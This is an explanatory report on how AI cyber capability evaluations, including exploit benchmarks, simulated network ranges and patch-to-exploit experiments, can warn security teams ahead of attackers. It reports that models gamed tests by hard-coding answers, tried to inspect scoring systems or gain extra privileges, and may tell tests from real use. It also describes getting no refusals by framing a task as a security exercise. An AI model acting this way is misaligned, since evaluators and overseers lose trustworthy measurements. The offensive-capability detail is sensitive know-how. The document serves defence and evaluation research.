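# Using AI Capability Evaluations to Warn Cyber Defenders Months Ahead

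## How model tests can warn defenders

AI developers and government institutes test how well new AI models can break into computer systems, often months before people who would misuse this ability can get a comparable model. In early 2026 the US developer Anthropic tested an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that it could discover serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Anthropic published this finding on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave about fifty organisations early access to the model for defence, and predicted that other models would soon have similar abilities.

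A security team could treat such an announcement as advance notice of what attackers will later be able to do. How much the team can rely on that notice depends on several assumptions.

### Flaws, exploits and models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. It let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the maintainers did not know about it and so no fix existed.

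An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a security flaw. An attack requires both finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that these are separate skills, and a model can have one without much of the other. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The target was a test version of the engine without some of its usual protections. A defender who had heard only that models were good at finding flaws would have missed the more dangerous improvement in writing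 exploits.

A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. It protects only machines where it is installed, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to public flaws that already have a patch. They gave Mythos Preview the catalogue numbers of such flaws in Linux, along with the code changes that fixed them, and it wrote exploits with no further human help. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, where a skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks. Defenders can therefore also treat such a result as a warning about slow patching.

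AI models are either closed or open-weight. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor what they do and cut them off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The most capable models at a given time make up the frontier, and the best of them are usually closed.

### Who runs the tests

A cyber capability evaluation tests what a model can do in offensive cybersecurity. The developer usually runs the first tests, because nobody else has the model yet. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to check them. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting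 with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

Specialist firms do similar work. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sets out the skills the firm looks for in frontier models. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. It began by questioning models in chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve hidden text. It later added cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps.

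Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. Its agreements also allow for classified testing, so some of what it learns may never reach ordinary security teams. On 29 September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, and NIST now lists the centre on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

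The centre also assesses open-weight models from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Unlike tests of unreleased models, these tests show defenders whether an ability is already available to anyone who downloads the model.

### From a test result to a warning

Getting from a test result to a useful warning takes four steps:

1. The test measures a real ability.
2. That ability will reach attackers after some delay.
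3. Attackers will use it.
4. Defenders can do something useful before then.

All four have to hold. If a security team gave each an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. They overstate it when the model has seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Anthropic's researchers noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit old Linux flaws, which is one reason they turned to zero-days, which cannot have been in the training data. Tests also overstate a model's ability when the target is too easy. The UK institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the institute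 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether well-defended systems would withstand such attacks.

Underestimating a model's ability is a worse error for a warning system than overestimating it, because defenders may get no warning. Testers may fail at elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability with suitable tools, prompts and computing budget. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions models from which outsiders reportedly got more than pre-release testing had found. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A test can also become too easy, and it no longer registers improvement once the best models score near the top.

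If the ability is real, it could reach attackers through an open-weight model, a rival's closed model with weak safeguards, or the original developer's own product if users find ways around its protections. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class" models, about as capable in cybersecurity as Mythos Preview, within 6 to 12 months. This forecast applies to attackers only if some of those companies release their models without adequate protection, which Anthropic thought possible. If all of them kept effective controls, the delay before attackers gain the ability could be much longer. It could also be shorter than a comparison of models suggests, because attackers can run a weaker model for longer or build better tools around it.

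A test score cannot show whether attackers will bother to use a model's abilities. Criminals who make money from stolen passwords have little need for a novel attack on an operating system. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the general objection in its title, and examines how attackers use language models as well as what the models can do. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that only highly capable groups are likely to exploit frontier AI fully in the near term. It predicts that most other criminals will buy services that package the ability for them, for instance by adapting public exploits. Anthropic's tests give some reason to doubt that expertise will remain a barrier for long, because engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit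 in the evening and had a working one by morning. But those engineers had legitimate access and did not need to hide, choose a victim or get paid.

Finally, a correct warning doesn't help defenders who can't act on it. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and by June Anthropic was describing checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Some old software has no one left to fix it. Some defenders cannot get an equivalent model because of price, infrastructure or another country's export decision, a danger that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) examines. There is evidence that notice combined with access can help. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that after firms with early access to Mythos Preview began disclosing more flaws, the share that attackers exploited within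 a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Those were large US technology firms, though, and their position is very different from that of a hospital that only reads the announcement.

### Threat intelligence and release thresholds

Security teams already receive ordinary threat intelligence, which covers active attackers. Analysts assemble it from criminal forums, traces of past break-ins and AI providers' records of how customers use their models. For example, Google's threat analysts discovered LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model during an attack to generate new code. A finding like that gives defenders something specific to look for.

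Such evidence proves that attackers have used AI, which no laboratory test can do. But it arrives only after someone has been attacked or at least targeted, and it is incomplete. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that providers' records miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and that investigators often struggle to tell from the traces of an attack whether the attacker used AI. (The essay also counts capability evaluations as threat intelligence, which is a broader use of the term.) A lack of reported AI attacks is therefore weak evidence that attackers lack the ability, though it is stronger evidence when models also do poorly on tests.

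Developers also use the same tests to decide how to release a model. Most large developers have published a framework with thresholds that trigger further scrutiny, stronger safeguards or limits on release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares these frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). As of January 2026, OpenAI's "High" threshold covered a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, while Amazon's covered one that a moderately skilled person could use to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

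A threshold decision is still a poor substitute for a warning, and a defender learns little from hearing only that a model stayed below its developer's threshold. The decision concerns one company's model, and good safeguards on that model may be enough to justify its release. But a hospital or bank has to prepare for the next company's model, which those safeguards don't cover. The thresholds also focus on how much AI helps people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The companies also have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant".

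### Why a rough indicator can be enough

A test result used in this way is a lead indicator, a measurement that changes before the event it helps to predict. It does not have to show exactly when that event will happen. Cryptographers have long prepared for threats without knowing when they would arrive. Carlini and colleagues recall that NIST began work in 2016 on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, when such machines were probably more than a decade away. A rough idea of the danger was reason enough to start because replacing encryption everywhere takes so long.

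The same reasoning applies to ordinary budgets. Suppose a measure costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million if the expected attacks come. It is worth buying if the chance of those attacks is above 5%, so a team can justify it without knowing whether the chance is 20% or 60%. A forecast that attacks will come in 6 to 12 months can also be precise enough to plan with. If a team needs four months to get patching times down from weeks to days, it has to start within two months to be ready by the earliest date. Precision matters more when a measure is expensive and temporary, such as hiring extra staff to watch the network at night, because starting half a year early wastes a lot of money.

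Forecasts of test scores can be fairly accurate. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year, and judges them largely right. A defender could have inferred from this forecast that models would soon be much better at working with code, but not when a model would start writing reliable exploits, let alone when a criminal would have such a model.

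### What a usable warning contains

To act on a warning, a security team needs to know the capability, its likely users, a date range, how confident the forecasters are and what to do. Most public statements include only some of this.

A warning has to say which part of an attack has become easier, because a team can't choose a particular defence if it is told only that models are "better at hacking". Google DeepMind (2025) built a set of 50 challenges covering the whole course of an attack, from gathering information to developing malware, partly so that defenders could see where to concentrate their resources. The warning should also include the test conditions. For example, the UK institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and stated that nobody was defending the network.

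Likely users matter because a regional retailer and a defence contractor face different attackers. An ability that only a few state-backed groups can exploit is urgent for the contractor but much less so for the retailer, until someone packages it for sale. The date range should refer to when those users could have the ability, and should specify which event marks its start: another company finishing a model, the release of an open-weight model, or the first sale of a criminal tool. These events could be months apart.

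A warning is more informative if it states confidence in each claim separately rather than giving one overall figure. Forecasters may be nearly certain that a model can write exploits, fairly sure that others will match it within a year, and unsure who will use it. Readers can then update the right part when new evidence comes in. The recommended action also has to suit people who do not have the new model. Carlini and colleagues advised them to start looking for flaws with models already on sale, turn on automatic updates wherever possible and plan for critical flaws in old software that nobody supports any more. The UK institute's advice was more basic: install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs.

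By June 2026, a reader could have found most of a warning in these publications: models could take over weakly defended networks and write exploits from public patches, many more companies would probably have such models between December 2026 and June 2027, and organisations should patch faster and fix basic security weaknesses before then. But Anthropic gave no probability for its dates and did not say which attackers would get the ability first.

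## Controlled tests of what models can attack

Testers check whether a model really has a dangerous ability by giving it tasks that range from a single puzzle to a simulated company network. Puzzles take so little computing that testers can run them many times on every new model. Network simulations are closer to the attacks that worry security teams, but each attempt can take a lot of computing, so testers often make only about ten.

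### Puzzles and known flaws

The AI Security Institute sorts its capture-the-flag puzzles by difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Each challenge is designed to have a solution, and knowing this is a large hint. An attacker looking at a real product doesn't know whether there is a way in. Each challenge also covers a narrow skill, whereas a break-in usually takes several skills in sequence.

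*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects. A model receives a written description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. In 2025 the best combinations of model and agent software succeeded about 20% of the time. By August 2026 one model had scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

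Public security notices often describe flaws in much the same way as CyberGym does, so a high score suggests that attackers could reproduce a flaw soon after reading about it, at least where they have the source code. The skill also carries over to flaws that nobody has described. The CyberGym researchers' work uncovered 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete past fixes. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to cover discovering a flaw, triggering it and writing a fix. It includes 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects, and its repair scores are evidence of how much models can help defenders.

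### From a crash to control of the program

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) criticizes CyberGym and similar tests for treating a crash as success. Crashing a program is an early stage of exploiting it. A skilled attacker goes on to gain some control over the program's memory, get past the protections around it and finally make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A test that stops at the crash doesn't measure whether a model can take over the program or only crash it.

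The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other products. All became public in 2024 or later. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each one, which gives some idea of how hard they are to exploit. The model gets the patch, a short description and a working copy of the engine with its normal defences on. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Software checks 16 milestones, using random values that change between checks so that a model cannot earn credit by printing an expected answer.

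Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw and counted the furthest stage it reached. The table covers four of the nine models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
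| Gained control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a fault in the engine from affecting the rest of the program. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview did somewhat better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on crashes, at 37 flaws to 27. On full exploits, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored 0. Epoch AI reports that sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Whether two models look equally dangerous depends a good deal on which stage of an attack the benchmark measures.

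Mythos Preview was also fairly consistent, typically succeeding in two of its three runs on the flaws it fully exploited. A run cost about $204 on average. In one case it carried out an approach that Lee and another experienced exploit writer had discussed privately and rejected as too complex to work reliably. That should make defenders cautious about human estimates of which flaws are too hard to exploit.

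British and American government testers used the benchmark in July 2026 to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### Simulated company networks

An exploit gets an attacker into one program. To steal a company's data, the attacker usually has to move through several machines, collecting passwords and finding new weaknesses. The UK institute built a cyber range, "The Last Ones", to test whether models can do this.

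The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data from a protected internal database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which also lets forecasters compare the range with tasks of other lengths. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that testers group the steps into nine milestones, so that a model gets partial credit for an attack that stalls. The model works through a simple agent program with a standard set of security-testing tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

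Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. MindStudio, a software company, reports on its blog that GPT-5.5's first result was 2 completions in 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If both had a true success rate of 25%, a score of 3 to 2 would be common. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it counts every attempt, including those that fail. It was also useful to defenders before any model had finished the attack, because a model that reliably gets halfway through can already save a human attacker much of the work.

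Mythos Preview failed on another of the institute's ranges, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure is only weak evidence that it can't attack the equipment itself.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a much harder range called "Zero Energy". It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route to victory planted by its designers, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

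Without a planted route, a model has to find weaknesses that the designers may not know about, as a real attacker would. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make it unlikely that the range was easy. They also show how abrupt the change was, because a defender following this test would have seen no successes until a model succeeded every time.

### Turning published fixes into exploits

Ranges measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Patch-gap experiments measure how long a fix can be public before someone uses it to build an exploit. This is a narrower measurement, but security teams can act on it more directly.

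Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, ran two such experiments at Anthropic. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many users have not yet patched. For the first experiment, they chose 18 security fixes to the JavaScript engine in Firefox. They gave each model the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the confidential bug report and cut off internet access.

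The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. It then had to write an exploit that could read a secret from a file outside the engine's reach. It produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale, produced 11 crashes but only two exploits.

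For these fixes, the median delay between Mozilla publishing the code and shipping the new version was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues picked Firefox partly because its users get fixes sooner than users of most software. The browser downloads updates automatically, and Mozilla releases them quickly by industry standards.

Their second experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program before and after the patch, together with Microsoft's short public notice. The flaws date from after the models' training data ended. To succeed, a model had to start as an ordinary user on a live Windows machine and gain full control of it. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine and eight to gain full control, at an average of about $2,000 each. None of Anthropic's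 other models gained full control with any of them.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Security teams that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on judgments about human attackers.

In June, only a restricted group could use Mythos Preview. Four months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI ran a similar experiment, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. GLM-5.3 had a harder starting point in one respect. Mozilla puts its security fixes in public code before it ships them and describes them as routine improvements, so the model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, using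 only what was public on the day of each release (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours.

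| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| What it received | One security fix at a time | Program before and after the patch, with Microsoft's notice | All public information on release day |
| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Kernel of a running system | Complete browser |
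| Working exploits | 8 from 18 fixes | 8 from 21 patches | 6 of 6 versions |
| Time or cost | About 12 hours for all eight | About $2,000 each | About $1,000 and at most 48 hours each |

In the Epoch AI test, the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla had not yet fixed or published. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Several attacks appear to have shared that flaw, so six successes out of six probably overstate how easily GLM-5.3 could attack the next six versions.

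The $1,000 also excludes the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success. An attacker might spend less, since they can test against real websites and don't need to write up the results. But a newcomer with $1,000 and no preparation is unlikely to be able to repeat the experiment.

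### From a test result to a patching deadline

Google DeepMind based its 50 challenges on a method that helps security teams decide what to do first, which a list of scores does not. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes how the company examined more than 12,000 real attempts, from 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. It grouped them into seven common types, such as phishing and malware, and split each attack into stages from first scouting to final damage. It then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources from attackers and where AI could change the amount needed.

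A model's help matters most at the stages where an attacker lacks something they need. Suppose a criminal group needs 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit and another three days to find victims and deliver the attack. A model that found victims and delivered the attack instantly would save three days, while one that wrote the exploit in one day would save 29. The second model should worry defenders much more, even if the first has a higher average score across all stages.

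Exploit writing used to be slow. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Xiao and colleagues' own experiments suggest that writing an exploit can now take hours.

A company with 1,000 Windows laptops could use that result to set a patching deadline. Its current policy is to install patches within 14 days, and it patches roughly the same number of laptops each day.

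1. Under the old assumption, an attack arrives on day 33. All the laptops have had the patch for more than two weeks.
2. If a model writes the exploit in one day and delivery still takes three, the attack arrives on day 4. The company has patched about 286 laptops, and 714 are exposed.
3. To have every laptop patched by then, the company needs a four-day deadline.
4. If attackers choose their victims and prepare delivery before the patch comes out, the attack could arrive on day 1. The company would then need to patch within a day, or protect the laptops in some other way until it can.

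The deadline should be shortened even if the measurement is imprecise, though by how much is uncertain. If the exploit took a week instead of a day, the attack would arrive on day 10, when 286 laptops would still be unpatched. The old deadline was never entirely safe, because nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws took less than a month.

Four days is fast by current standards. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as an example of relatively quick patching. It typically offers a patch to 90% of enrolled devices after seven days and forces a restart on day 11. A company that patches faster has less time to check whether a patch breaks something, so it may want to reserve the short deadline for the most serious flaws. The flaws in the Windows experiment are useful only to attackers who can already run code on the machine. A flaw that lets an attacker break in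 over the internet should have an even shorter deadline. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

A deadline for installing updates cannot solve the Firefox problem, because even users who install every update on the first day have no protection against a flaw whose fix is public but not yet shipped. If Mozilla releases a version every week and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, even the newest version is open to attack for about five days. Only the developer can prevent this, and Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. In the meantime, a company can limit what an attacker gains from a compromised browser, such as by keeping sensitive files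 off machines that people use to browse the web.

Once AI has removed one bottleneck, another stage becomes the slowest. In the laptop example, delivery now accounts for three of the four days, so testers should look there next. Such an analysis can also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, Flynn and colleagues at DeepMind judged that the models then available, in isolation, were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but Mythos Preview appeared a year later.

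### Where tests overstate the threat

The Last Ones has no defenders, which can make a large difference over a long attack. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the intrusion at each of the 32 steps, a model that always succeeded on the undefended range would succeed about 52% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, it would succeed about 19% of the time.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that models attacking defended networks set off honeypots, which are decoys that alert defenders to an intruder, and left other warning signs. They also overlooked hidden ways in and got different results when they repeated the same task. The study concluded in June that existing systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The December results on Zero Energy weaken that conclusion for the newest models, which succeeded in every completed run against stronger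 controls. Even so, security controls are a different obstacle from staff who respond to an attack, and a company that monitors its network around the clock has better odds of stopping one than results from an undefended range imply.

Tests also tend to start partway through an attack. The UK institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network, and Lee and Brumley gave their models the patch for each flaw. ExploitBench does not measure whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the software, evade antivirus tools or keep the attacker's access after a restart. Lee and Brumley warn against treating its scores as the success rate of real attacks.

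Models can also reach correct answers by breaking the rules or taking shortcuts. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 sometimes broke the rules of a test. Lee and Brumley searched the records of their main experiment and found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, a shortcut that works once and then fails. They also found 19 cases of models trying to inspect the scoring system or gain extra privileges. None of this earned credit, because the scoring software changed the addresses between checks and the test environment blocked the other attempts. Xiao and colleagues had to guard against similar tricks in the Windows experiment, and had another model rerun each exploit and read its code. A score is less trustworthy when testers do not describe such checks.

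Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, as both the UK institute and Anthropic did. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can do with that product today, but they are useful to a defender preparing for an open-weight model of equal ability, since anyone can remove that model's safeguards. Safeguards may not help much even when they are on. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, described the task as a security exercise and got no refusals.

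### Where tests understate it

Better elicitation can bring out more of a model's ability, but its effect is hard to predict. Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders, such as a prompt to continue when a model stopped early. With these, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the V8 sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. When they ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it fully exploited one flaw that it had only partly exploited before, and an average run cost $10 instead of $51. A tester who tried only one of these set-ups could have badly misjudged GPT-5.5's ability or cost.

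None of these changes brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview's 18 full exploits. Many failed runs ended well before the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley infer that the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning and would not have got much further with a larger budget. But a run would also end early if a model gave up on a problem it could have solved. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examines this possibility on the same 41 flaws by comparing agents that stop when they choose with agents that continue from a summary of their work. As its title suggests, when an agent stops is a poor measure of what it can do.

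Attackers can also surround a model with better software than testers use. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that defenders should assess the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. The consultancy sells cyber services and may benefit from this conclusion, but the Codex result also supports it on a small scale.

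Computing budgets matter more on long attacks. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the UK institute expects it would have got further with more. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at that limit. An attacker can also try several targets. A model that takes over 3 networks in 10 has about an 83% chance of taking over at least one of five similar networks, if the attempts are independent. A 30% success rate is therefore more useful to an extortionist who will take money from anyone than to a spy who needs one particular company's secrets.

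Flynn and colleagues found that existing evaluations often neglected evasion, in which attackers hide their presence, and persistence, in which they keep their access for a long time. They thought AI could be particularly effective at both. A model could therefore become much better at staying hidden without any change in its published scores, and security teams would get no warning that their monitoring was becoming less effective.

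CyberGym is already nearly too easy to measure further progress. Its top score rose from 20% to about 85% in little more than a year, leaving room for only about 15 more points. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his firm had judged public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, and that its AI agents had surpassed every one of them within four weeks. In April 2026, the UK institute wrote that its own undefended ranges would also become too easy to separate the best models as capabilities improved.

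The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, lasted no longer before a model solved it. Kovacs (2026) reported on it in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, the day after the institute published its results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which sets only a lower limit on its ability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in twenty, and a far stronger one would get the same score. To see how much the next model improves, testers will need a harder range or a measure that can still change, such as how much an attack costs or how long it goes unnoticed.

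## Trend lines and forecasts of cyber capability

Individual tests soon become too easy, but researchers can track progress for longer by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80%. If time horizons have grown steadily, forecasters can extend the trend to estimate the abilities of next year's models before anyone has trained them.

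### How to estimate a time horizon

The research non-profit METR developed the method for software engineering, and the UK's AI Security Institute has applied it to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Give every task a human completion time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
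2. Run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.
3. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 80%.
4. Do the same for the most capable models of each period, and fit an exponential curve through their horizons.

The result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, which means AISI would expect it to complete about four in five tasks of that length if they resemble those in the suite and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

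A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 1 to 1, and those odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 15-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is therefore an hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The 50% horizon is more relevant to a criminal who can easily fail and try again, and the 80% horizon is more relevant to an intruder whose first mistake would alert the victim.

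If horizons double every *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is:

horizon after *t* months = current horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that *d* was 8 months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over six months, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 27 minutes under the first estimate (16 × 2^(6/8)) and about 39 minutes under the second (16 × 2^(6/4.7)). Over a year, it would grow to about 45 minutes under the first and 94 minutes under the second, so the revision more than doubles the one-year forecast.

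A security team can also use the formula to estimate a date. For example, a hospital might need 12 months to replace an old system and want to finish before models can complete eight-hour attacks. If models can now complete two-hour attacks, the horizon has to double twice. That takes 16 months at the slower rate, which leaves the hospital four months to spare. At the faster rate it takes 9.4 months, and the hospital finishes more than two months late.

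### What the cyber studies found

Sean Peters made an early estimate for hacking in mid-2025 in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, using five existing benchmarks with tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. He called the work a rough research note. In 2026 the safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares their estimates with AISI's and with a figure that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

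| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The newest estimates for hacking, 4.7 and 5.7 months, are fairly close. They are not fully independent, because both were made with METR's method and any flaw in it would affect both. AISI and Lyptus each found that progress has sped up. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that the newest models in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

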